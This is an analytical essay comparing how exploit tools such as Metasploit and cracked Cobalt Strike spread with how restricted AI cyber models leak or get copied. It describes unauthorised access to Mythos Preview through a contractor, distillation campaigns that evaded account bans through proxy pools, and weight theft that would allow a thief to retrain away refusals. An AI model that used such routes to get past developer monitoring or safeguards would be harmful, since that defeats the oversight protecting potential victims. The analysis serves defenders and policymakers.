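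One would expect this if attackers choose flaws for their own reasons rather than simply using whatever code appears. But the figures are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise in attacks, and they come from only 13 organisations, including Google and Microsoft, whose customers fix flaws unusually quickly. In the Cyentia Institute's data, organisations fixed half the flaws in Google and Microsoft products within about 22 days, compared with roughly 900 days for Linux and SAP software. Extra exploits might do more damage where organisations take years to apply patches.

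Many serious attackers also don't need public code. Recorded Future's *H1 2025 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* counted 161 newly disclosed flaws under attack in the first half of 2025, and only 42% had a public demonstration. State-sponsored groups carried out more than half of the attacks that researchers could attribute.

Free exploits probably affect how many people attack a flaw more than whether anyone does. A well-funded group can write its own exploits, as Rapid7 has long argued, but the less skilled attackers who follow often cannot.

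### What defenders gained

The Cyentia Institute found no sign that public exploits led the organisations it studied to fix flaws sooner. Metasploit's supporters say that they do, because an exploit proves a flaw is real. The organisations took 63 days on average to fix flaws whose exploit came before the patch, compared with 53 days when the patch came first. Some of the ten-day difference may be time spent waiting for the patch, since the institute counted from the day the flaw was published.

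Exploits may still prompt a software maker to respond faster to a flaw. Rapid7 (2012) said this happened with Internet Explorer, after Metasploit's developers and two other contributors wrote a module for a flaw over a weekend. It said an earlier Java exploit had the same effect. Rapid7 may well be right, but it owns Metasploit and was describing only two cases.

There is better evidence that exploits help people write detection rules, at least in principle. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) presents a system that converts public exploit code into rules for finding attacks in a company's logs. For 33 flaws that had both a public exploit written in Python and a published rule, the exploit came out a median of 22 days before the first rule. A defender with such a system could have started looking for attacks about three weeks earlier. An opinion article in SC Media argues that AI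 can now turn an exploit into a rule within seconds.

In the Cyentia Institute's older data, detection signatures came out more slowly when the exploit was released before the patch, probably because researchers and security companies had not coordinated. Writing signatures automatically might shorten the delay, but attackers get the exploit at the same time as defenders and can use it right away.

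Attackers who borrow public code are also easier to recognise. Litvak built signatures from open-source tools' code, which is harder to disguise than a piece of text. The Daily Swig reports that Intezer used this approach to find nearly undetected tools in which the hacking group Lazarus had included a public library.

Perhaps the best-measured benefit of Metasploit is that its catalogue helps defenders choose which flaws to fix first. Companies have to choose because the typical one fixed only about 15.5% of its open flaws each month, according to research cited by Jacobs and colleagues. Jacobs and colleagues compared several simple rules for choosing and found that fixing every flaw with a Metasploit module would have covered 14.9% of the flaws under attack in the following month. Fixing every flaw on the US government's official list of known exploited flaws would have covered 5.9%, and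 a smaller share of that list was under attack than of Metasploit's catalogue. Garrity also argues, in *Weaponized Vulnerabilities Deserve a Seat at The Prioritization Table*, that defenders should prioritize flaws that have a working exploit.

It is difficult to know how much credit Metasploit deserves for this, because the correlation is consistent with two explanations. The catalogue is a free and accurate warning if attackers would have used those flaws anyway, but if they used them because of the modules, it is a warning about a danger that it helped create.

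The evidence that free tools help train defenders is all testimony. Supporters say that the tools educate defenders, keep penetration testers up to date and bring new people into an industry short of staff. Many professionals learned by carrying out attacks in a laboratory, which probably teaches more than reading about them. But nobody has shown how many break-ins those professionals prevented, or how many would have learned as much from tools with restricted access. A penetration test that persuades a sceptical manager to fix a server may also prevent a disaster, but no database records it. Litvak, who had collected more data than most, told The Daily Swig that hard data on the benefits was still missing. He doubted the value of the most complete toolkits, since they give an intruder everything in one package.

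Metasploit's record cannot prove either Saxe's view that defenders gained from it or Hadrian's view that it is a warning. The evidence suggests that releasing an exploit before a patch does more harm than good. For the Framework as a whole, a modest net benefit and a modest net harm are both plausible, so developers should not cite its history as proof that publishing a powerful offensive tool turns out well.

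### HDMoore's Law

In 2011 the security researcher Joshua Corman summed up the problem as "HDMoore's Law": "Casual Attacker power grows at the rate of Metasploit." The name is a play on HD Moore, who created Metasploit, and Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

Rich (2013), in *Shattered Windows*, explained that Metasploit's large community turned new flaws into modules quickly, sometimes within hours. A casual attacker, who cannot or will not write an exploit, therefore only has to wait for one. A columnist described doing this in Linux Pro Magazine's *How hacking got easy*. When a friend challenged him to write an exploit for a flaw in the internet's address system, he asked why he should bother when someone else would publish one within days or weeks, and someone did.

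Corman's law gives defenders a practical minimum standard, though it is a slogan, since nobody has a unit for an attacker's power. An organisation may not be able to stop a foreign intelligence service, but it should be able to stop someone whose only resource is a free copy of Metasploit. An interviewee in TechTarget's *Metasploit Review* called the toolkit "the low bar" for this reason. An organisation can check whether it meets this standard by running Metasploit against its own systems.

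The standard also covers fairly few flaws. Jacobs and colleagues counted 94 that gained a Metasploit module in 2022, while the public catalogue grew by more than 25,000. Checking 94 flaws a year means fewer than two a week, which is feasible for a security team that could never investigate 25,000.

But if the law is right, improvements to Metasploit raise the level of defense that organizations need. A bank with its own security staff can use each new module to test itself. A small clinic without security staff faces the same better-equipped attackers but benefits little, unless its software updates itself or someone else looks after its network. Publishing modules may therefore help defenders on average but leave the weakest ones worse off.

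### A fixed exploit and a general capability

A Metasploit exploit normally depends on one known flaw. Once a machine's owner installs the right patch, the exploit stops working there, however many people have a copy. Old exploits can stay useful for years because some owners never install the patch. An exploit for a 2003 Windows flaw still ranked fourth in Rapid7's monthly ranking of exploits in December 2012. But every owner could install the patch, and each one who did reduced the number of machines the exploit worked on.

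Patching a single flaw does not protect a machine from a capable AI model, because the model can look for another. Mosk describes Mythos Preview as forming and testing its own guesses about where a program might fail.

Unlike a Metasploit module, Mythos Preview can also plan a route through a network and adapt during an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from scouting to complete takeover. According to Mosk, the model finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody was defending the network, so a real company would have been harder to attack.

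This weakens several of Metasploit's benefits for defenders. A team can run a Metasploit module and learn whether its exploit works on a particular machine. If the team runs a model instead and finds nothing, a second attempt or next month's model might still succeed. Signatures also become less useful if, as Moore expects, attackers create a new exploit for each target. And a model has no catalogue of its abilities that a company can use to decide what to patch.

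The generality of AI models also helps defenders. Metasploit can demonstrate a flaw but can't repair the program, whereas a model can suggest a patch, write a detection rule and search the logs for signs of an intruder, so a defender gains far more from a good model than from a good exploit. But an attacker can act on a discovery at once, while the defender's patch has to reach every affected machine.

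AI also changes what a developer achieves by keeping an exploit private. PentesterLab (2026) describes a flaw in WordPress, the popular website software, for which other people had working exploits before its discoverers published their findings. Carlini and colleagues found that a language model, Mythos Preview, could work backwards from a patch to the flaw. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces a tracker in which the average time until a public exploit appeared fell from 2.3 years for exploited flaws published in 2018 to about three hours for those published in the first half of 2026. The second figure is too low because it leaves out 2026 flaws whose exploits have yet to appear, but the average has probably still fallen.

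In 2012, an attacker who lacked the skill to write an exploit had to wait for someone to publish a module. With a capable model and a patch to study, that attacker may no longer have to wait. Publishing one more exploit therefore adds less danger than it used to, and much less than publishing a model that can write exploits. Under an updated version of Corman's law, the casual attacker's power would grow with the best model that anyone can download and run without safeguards. Defenders would then need a model at least that good to test their systems against what a casual attacker could do.

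## Whether licences and vetting keep restricted tools from misuse

Cobalt Strike, the commercial tool that Mudge developed from Armitage, is a much better test than Metasploit of whether a restricted tool stays restricted, because Rapid7 never restricted Metasploit's exploits. Cobalt Strike's owner checks buyers before selling them a licence, but criminals have been using the software for about ten years.

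### Cobalt Strike's vetted buyers and cracked copies

Cobalt Strike came out in 2012, and the software company Fortra, then called HelpSystems, bought it in 2020, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft, Fortra get court order to disrupt Cobalt Strike*. Once penetration testers are inside a network, they use it to imitate what an intruder would do next. A small program called Beacon runs on each compromised machine and carries out commands sent from the tester's control server.

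Criminals use Cobalt Strike in the same way as security testers. The UK's National Crime Agency describes attacks that begin when a victim opens a malicious link or attachment, which installs the tool's Beacon program. The intruder can then study the machine, steal data and install ransomware, which locks the victim's files for ransom. The legal version comes with training guides and videos, so even a beginner can learn to use a pirated copy.

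Fortra vets customers for its Cobalt Strike tool, and they must also follow usage restrictions and export controls, according to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023). Criminals avoided these controls by using cracked copies, in which someone has disabled the licence check. The National Crime Agency dates their use to the mid-2010s. The supply grew in November 2020, when someone posted the source code of version 4.0 on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Thomas's *Cracked Brute Ratel C4 framework proliferates across the cybercriminal underground*.

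Microsoft linked the ransomware families associated with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. Some hospitals had to cancel procedures or delay chemotherapy. The count covers all attacks by those families, so it does not show that each one depended on Cobalt Strike. Microsoft also saw groups acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use cracked copies.

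Vetting may have kept the newest versions scarcer, since Microsoft said that criminals tended to steal older ones. But Gallagher's *The Phantom Menace* found that version 4.7 had been on file-sharing sites since autumn 2022 and that later versions were for sale by the following spring, so some criminals could evidently get fairly recent versions.

### The court order and Operation Morpheus

On 31 March 2023, a US federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that health organisations use to share warnings about cyberattacks, to disrupt the servers that criminals were using with cracked copies. The three could then notify internet providers and national emergency teams, which helped take the servers offline.

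The lawsuit included copyright claims because the criminals had altered and abused both companies' code. Rapid7 would have a much weaker copyright claim against a criminal who used the Metasploit Framework, because the Framework's licence lets anyone copy and change it. Cobalt Strike's restrictive licence did not keep criminals from getting the tool, but it gave Fortra grounds to sue them.

In the last week of June 2024, police forces from seven countries targeted servers running malicious instances of Cobalt Strike in Operation Morpheus. The National Crime Agency, which led the operation, counted 690 instances at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of them (86%) were offline.

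Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024) makes clear that these are counts of internet addresses. One group may use several. A group that loses its server still has its copy of the program and can rent another server the next day. The investigation behind that one week of action began in 2021.

In March 2025, Fortra said that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years, and that it and its partners had seized more than 200 malicious domains. It said they now took a server down, on average, within a week of detecting it in the United States and within two weeks worldwide. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) attributes much of the increase in speed to automated notices to hosting companies.

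The takedown times are probably the most useful of these figures, because they limit how long criminals can run an attack from one server. The 80% figure is harder to interpret, because Fortra gave neither a starting number nor a method and could count only the copies it could see.

Recorded Future's data make the 80% fall reported by Fortra look less certain. Recorded Future detected only slightly fewer Cobalt Strike servers in 2025 than in 2024, although its count includes lawful use. If 700 out of 1,000 servers were unauthorised at the start, an 80% cut would leave 140 of those, and the total would drop to 440 if the number of lawful servers stayed the same. The two companies' figures do not necessarily conflict, because most of the drop could have come before 2024, or Recorded Future's improving detection could have hidden part of it. But outsiders cannot check Fortra's figure.

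### Brute Ratel and Shellter Elite

Chetan Nayak, who developed the Cobalt Strike competitor Brute Ratel, also vetted buyers and could revoke the licence of a customer who used the tool for crime. Thomas mentions reports that some attackers set up sham American companies to pass the vetting.

In September 2022, somebody uploaded a copy of version 1.2.2 to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files and shares them with security researchers. A Russian-speaking group called Molecules then bypassed the licence check, and the cracked version spread through the main criminal forums. Nayak could no longer revoke access to those copies, because Molecules had altered the code that enforced his decisions.

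Brute Ratel did not replace Cobalt Strike among criminals, though many people in the industry had expected it to. Gallagher, of the security company Sophos, found fewer than 20 detections of Brute Ratel among Sophos customers between September 2022 and March 2023, compared with thousands for Cobalt Strike. It was still a minor tool in 2025, when the security company Bridewell counted 315 instances, or 3.1% of the offensive tools it tracked (*2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report*, 2026).

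Gallagher suggests several reasons. The leak gave security companies a copy of the tool to study, and they soon updated their products to detect it. Some criminals disliked the interface, and they already had free, cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Nayak's later controls may also have kept newer versions from everyone except groups that could hide behind a front company.

The black-market price partly supports the last explanation. Sellers were asking $4,000 for a recent version, $1,000 more than Nayak charged. Vetting therefore seems to have raised the price for criminals, though a ransomware gang could easily afford the difference.

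Shellter Elite, which hides programs from antivirus software, leaked much faster, even though its makers also sold only to companies they had vetted. SecurityWeek reported that version 11.0 came out on 16 April 2025 and that by the end of the month criminals were using Shellter to deliver infostealers, which collect saved passwords and similar data.

The makers of Shellter Elite blamed a company that had recently bought licences. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), they said their vetting had prevented any such incident since February 2023. That may well be true, but one careless or dishonest customer was enough to leak the tool. They also complained that nobody had told them about the abuse, although there had been signs of it for several months. They released an update, but it had no effect on the leaked version, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers abuse Shellter Elite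 after software leak, vendor confirms*.

All three makers' software runs on the customer's computer and has to include its licence check, so a skilled programmer can find the check and remove it. Only one person has to do this, because everyone else can copy the result. The maker can't see who is using the copy or against whom, and can't switch it off, so criminals can go on using an old version for years.

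Leaked tools lose some value as defenders learn to recognise them. Thomas says that security products focused on Cobalt Strike after the 2020 leak, and that it then worked less well for attackers. Cobalt Strike remained the most common tool of its kind for years, so the decline was slow.

### Whether criminals moved to free tools

Controls on a commercial tool achieve less if criminals can replace it with a free one, and many already had. Gallagher found that Sophos detected Meterpreter, Metasploit's remote-control payload, far more often than the commercial tool Cobalt Strike.

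The most likely replacement for Cobalt Strike is Sliver, which is free and open source. Recorded Future, Bridewell and Spamhaus (which tracks malicious servers) have all followed both tools. Spamhaus's figures come from its *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2026).

| Tracker and measure | Period | Cobalt Strike | Sliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future, share of tool servers | 2024 to 2025 | About two thirds to just over half | Lost fifth place |
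| Bridewell, share of tools tracked | 2024 to 2025 | 42% to 38.4% | About 15% to 23.2% |
| Spamhaus, number of detections | Second half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 3,451 to 1,110 | 1,904 to 3,008 |

The trackers agree that Cobalt Strike has declined but disagree about which tools gained. In Recorded Future's data, Sliver slipped in the rankings while other tools grew. Bridewell also reported that the number of Cobalt Strike servers fell by at least 34%. But it gives two totals for 2025, 3,944 and more than 6,000, so the shares in the table are safer to use than that percentage.

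Spamhaus recorded by far the largest change. Its detections of Cobalt Strike fell by 2,341, while its detections of Sliver rose by 1,104. Even if every new Sliver server belonged to someone who had given up Cobalt Strike, that would explain just under half of the fall. The rest of the missing Cobalt Strike servers may have switched to other tools or become harder to detect.

The timing also makes it hard to credit the police with Cobalt Strike's decline, because the steepest drop came about 18 months after Operation Morpheus in June 2024. Better detection by security products could explain the drop as easily as the takedowns could. Even so, some criminals probably switched to free tools. If they did, Fortra's campaign did more to protect its product's reputation than to reduce break-ins.

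### What hosting changes

Customers never have a copy of a hosted AI model, so they can't crack it and pass it on. An improved safeguard also applies to every user at once, whereas Fortra's improvements never reached the old copies.

Hosting also makes it harder to keep up a deception. A sham company that bought Brute Ratel could then use it in private. If the same company lied to get into Anthropic's or OpenAI's restricted tier, it would have to send every request through the developer's servers, where monitoring might reveal that its work did not match its application.

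Restricted access to a hosted model can still fail in at least five ways.

| Failure | What the outsider gets | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| A vetted customer misuses its account | Whatever that customer's permissions allow | Close the account |
| Someone steals a vetted account | The same, under the customer's name | Close the account, once somebody notices |
| Someone gets in through a supplier | Whatever the supplier's connection allows | Cut off the supplier, including its honest staff |
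| Someone gets past the safeguards on the general tier | Some of the help that the safeguards normally block | Correct the safeguards for all users |
| Someone steals the weights | The whole model, permanently | Nothing about the stolen copy |

An AI developer would lose control of its model as Fortra did of Cobalt Strike only if someone stole the weights, and it would then be worse off than Fortra. The thief would have no licence check to remove and could retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Because Fable and Mythos share weights, a thief who copied the public model would also have the restricted one. The thief would need expensive computers to run it, which cracked Cobalt Strike never required, but a government or a rich criminal group could get them.

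In the first four cases, the developer can act only after it notices a problem. The security keys and network limits that Anthropic and OpenAI now require make accounts harder to steal. They do little to stop a customer who passes vetting and then abuses the access, which is how Shellter's makers say they lost control of their software.

Monitoring is meant to catch customers who misuse a tool, but some customers do not want the developer to keep their requests. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated monitoring with zero data retention, in September 2026. This would suit a bank that does not want a list of its unrepaired flaws stored on another company's servers. But automated monitoring mainly finds the kinds of misuse its designers expected,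 and a developer that stores no requests can't search past ones when it learns of a new kind.

### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

On the day in April 2026 when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a small group from a private Discord channel got into Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier's access, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

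Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and that this job gave the group part of the access it needed. The group guessed where the model was online from information about Anthropic's earlier practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic had vetted the organisations in Glasswing, but the group came in through a contractor's systems and didn't have to crack any software or trick Anthropic into approving an application.

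Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). It also said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web. In SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*, a spokesperson said the breach had not spread beyond the contractor's environment.

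That is reassuring about Anthropic's own network but not about access control, because the group got the model it wanted. Fortune reported that the group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks. But the group had used the model continuously since its release and still had access when Bloomberg published the story.

Hosting a model is supposed to let its developer detect and stop intrusions like this one. Anthropic's wording suggests but does not prove that the company heard about the intrusion from outside. Misuse monitoring may have missed it because the group's requests were harmless. A developer also has to check who is connected, which is harder when the connection runs through a contractor's systems.

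Anthropic was still in a better position than Shellter's makers, who could do nothing about the leaked copy once they knew of it. Anthropic could close the group's route to the model, or even switch off the model for everyone, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The group would then have had only the answers it had saved.

### How much one failure exposes

Those saved answers could matter a great deal. Someone with a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike still has to find a way into a network before the tool is useful. Mythos can look for a way in, write the exploit and plan what to do next. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, reported a US official's statement that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during an authorised test. An outsider with a few weeks of similar access could build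 up a private stock of unknown flaws and keep it after the account was closed.

Hosting is the better choice for a capability that a company intends to restrict, even though a short failure of a hosted model could do more damage than a single leaked copy of an ordinary tool. Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike have been available to anyone who wanted them for about a decade, and Sophos recorded hundreds of real incidents involving them in the first quarter of 2023 alone. A developer that ends unauthorised access to a hosted model within days or weeks should limit misuse much better, provided nobody steals the weights.

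Public evidence can't show how often restricted access to a model fails. Outsiders can roughly measure the misuse of Cobalt Strike because its control servers are on the open internet. Recorded Future, Bridewell and Spamhaus get different answers, but another organisation could scan for the same servers and check. Most traces of a hosted model's misuse, however, are in the developer's own records, if it keeps any. A vetted consultant who asks for one more exploit than the job requires looks much like any other consultant, and a developer that catches one has little reason to announce it. The public learned from Bloomberg's reporting that a group had gained access to Mythos Preview, but might not have learned about a group that kept quiet.

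## How fast restricted AI capabilities are copied, and what the delay is worth

A restricted tier can lose its purpose without a leak. If another developer publishes a model with the same abilities, attackers can download it and no longer need to deceive Anthropic or OpenAI. By then the vetting has given defenders some time, and its value depends on how long the delay lasted and how they used it.

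A restricted capability can spread in three ways. A rival can train a model on the restricted model's answers, which is called distillation. A rival can also develop the capability through its own training. Someone can also get part of the same performance from a weaker model by giving it good tools. One company may well do all three at once.

### Training on another model's answers

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A developer picks a skill, such as programming, and writes many prompts that call for it. The stronger model, or teacher, answers them. The developer discards the bad answers and trains the weaker model, or student, to imitate the rest. The developer then tests the student and writes more prompts for whatever it still does badly. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts against a list of criteria, or invent practice tasks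 for it.

Distillation also works on a competitor's model if the competitor doesn't notice. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, marking of answers |
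| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools, operating a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, coordination of tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so these companies used proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' traffic. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

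The campaigns then grew. By September, Anthropic had counted seven since February, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Operators linked to Alibaba generated 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that they used more than 3,500 accounts and peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Each account averaged roughly 850 exchanges on the busiest day, while accounts in the February campaigns averaged fewer than 700 in total.

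Some developers could collect answers without opening an account, because proxy operators saved their customers' conversations with American models and sold the transcripts. The Hacker News also reported that other developers sent their users' requests to Claude without telling the users, and kept the replies for training.

These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported restrictions on selling them chips. It traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Outsiders can't check the counts, and the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student model learned from them.

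### Detecting distillation

A distillation request usually looks harmless. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which any business customer might want. The prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A cybersecurity classifier can often judge an exploit request in isolation, but a distillation classifier has to compare behaviour across many customers.

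Anthropic built classifiers to detect these patterns and prompts that try to get the model to write out its reasoning, which is especially useful for training. It shares warning signs with other developers and cloud companies. It is also working on making Claude's answers less useful for training another model without making them worse for customers. With Fable 5, it passed suspected distillation requests to a weaker model.

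Anthropic also tightened its checks on education, start-up and security research accounts, the types it said fraudsters exploited most often. This complicates vetted access, because a programme that gives security researchers extra permissions is also attractive to people trying to distil the model.

The growth between February and July suggests that these defences had not deterred anyone by the summer. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but probably not most of it.

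### What answers leave out

A student model learns only from the teacher model's outputs. It does not get the teacher's weights, skills that the prompts didn't draw out, or reasoning that the developer keeps hidden. The student's size and earlier training also limit how much it can learn.

A restricted tier adds a further obstacle, because a distiller who asks Fable for an exploit normally gets only a weaker model's answer. A rival would need access to Mythos, or some way past Fable's safeguards, to copy Mythos's exploit writing directly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that only one of its published cases from December 2025 to August 2026, a distillation case, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so there may have been others.

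The White House similarly said in an April 2026 memorandum that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing, for example, the cybersecurity abilities of GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

Both could be right, because a developer can distill general programming skill from the public tier, where nobody blocks it, and then use other methods to teach the student model to find and exploit flaws. Withholding Mythos's answers makes the copying slower and more expensive, but programming skill is much of what an exploit writer needs.

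### Rivals' own training

Z.ai's next models show how quickly this can happen. Z.ai kept the same base model for GLM-5.3, and its model page, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from its main collection of text. Z.ai says that cybersecurity ability developed faster than it expected and that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploitation.

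The improvement was partly deliberate. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had let GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. This kind of practice doesn't require a teacher model, because a computer can check whether an attack worked and the model can learn from the result. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Fable 5.

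Z.ai was also one of the seven companies that Anthropic accused of distillation, so outsiders can't tell how much of GLM-5.3's ability it copied and how much it developed. Anthropic argued in February that Chinese developers' apparent progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. If so, better classifiers would slow those developers. They would not stop a company that has capable programmers, enough chips and a way to score its model's attacks automatically.

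In August, Z.ai postponed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. In the meantime, it ran its own restricted tier, giving access to selected security partners. The restriction ended permanently when Z.ai published the weights.

Anthropic's researchers accepted that the gap had largely closed, writing in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the weights of GLM-5.3 came out at the end of August. By that measure, Glasswing's head start lasted a little under five months.

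### Weaker models with better tools

A model that searches for flaws works inside a harness, software that gives it tools, divides up the job and checks the results. A good harness can partly make up for a weaker model. Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* compared open-weight models with Anthropic's Opus. The open models did worse on harder programs, but a good harness closed most of the gap, and GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout. The comparison does not extend to Mythos, which was far better than Opus at writing exploits.

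In June, AISLE went further and said its system of AI agents was outperforming Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The main objection to its earlier test was that it gave small open models only the relevant pieces of code. The new results would answer that objection if the system found the flaws in whole programs without hints. But AISLE was describing its own product, which specialists had built, and an ordinary criminal would have to build or obtain something similar.

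Mozilla also found that tools mattered when it worked on securing its Firefox browser. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the company's success to more capable models and to better techniques for steering them, running them at scale and filtering out false reports. Other people can learn those techniques without access to Mythos.

The best evidence of what an open model can do comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's source code before it sends the finished update to users, leaving an interval known as the patch gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the open model GLM-5.3 security fixes from this interval. The model worked out what each fix repaired and wrote working exploits for six recent Firefox releases, at about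 $1,000 each. The exploits let an attacker read the files on a user's computer once the user loaded a web page.

Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview on the same kind of task. The model built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches, and it built complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine from 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows. The experiments show that an open model can now do a job that recently required scarce experts or a restricted model. They can't be used to rank the two models, because they used different patches and had different goals.

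Starting from a patch is easier than searching millions of lines of code, though, because the patch shows where the flaw was. An attacker also has to get people to visit the malicious page. Nobody has yet published an equally clear test in which a small open model, without help, finds the hardest flaws that Mythos discovered.

### How far behind the open models are

Estimates of the delay range from about two months to ten, partly because they measure different things.

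The most relevant figure for cybersecurity comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026). On the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's general capability index, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The UK's AI Security Institute found a slightly shorter delay using its own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 separate tasks, from ones a non-expert could do to ones that need ten years' experience, and several simulated networks for longer attacks. On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like models released four months before it. On the 32-step corporate attack that Mythos Preview had also attempted, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open models released in the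 first nine months of 2025 had trailed the frontier by six to ten months.

Delays are shorter on general tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between each open model and the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models in December with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI found an average delay of four months on its own general index between January and May.

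| Estimate | Subject | Open model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best at each date | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

The difference is partly due to the subject. Long attacks require a model to plan and recover from mistakes over many steps, and AISI found a wider gap on these than on short tasks. However, it had fewer simulated networks and considered that evidence weaker. Barry and Raschka also rated different models, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released on 4 November, after Barry's article.

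The measured lag also depends on the dates used to start and end the count. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day its weights came out. The 93-day figure from December includes the 29 days since that release, and it will keep rising until a better open model appears. Raschka also leaves out closed models that the public couldn't use, so his figure is less suitable for judging a restricted tier. If a developer gives vetted defenders a model two months before everyone else, the defenders' head start is two months longer than his method would show.

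The measured lag can also depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so a small gap on a public benchmark can understate how far behind open models are.

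The Australian writer Tom Uren was too early when he declared restriction pointless in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GLM-5.2, the best open model that month, and judged it "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. Uren was right, though, to support the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, in telling organisations to prepare for attackers with powerful AI.

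Open models have improved quickly since then. By CAISI's measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, and GLM-5.3 followed in August. But AISI warned that its result did not predict how long open developers would need to match April's unusually large improvement in closed models. If they needed 6.5 months, the middle of Barry's range, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview was due in late October. Fasano and colleagues thought it had arrived two months earlier. Five to six and a half months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the head start Anthropic gave its partners.

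### What the delay bought

Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software in that time, according to Fasano and colleagues. Mozilla had the clearest success, fixing 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

Most projects have fewer staff than Mozilla. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws found by its AI models. The security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). On these numbers, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws.

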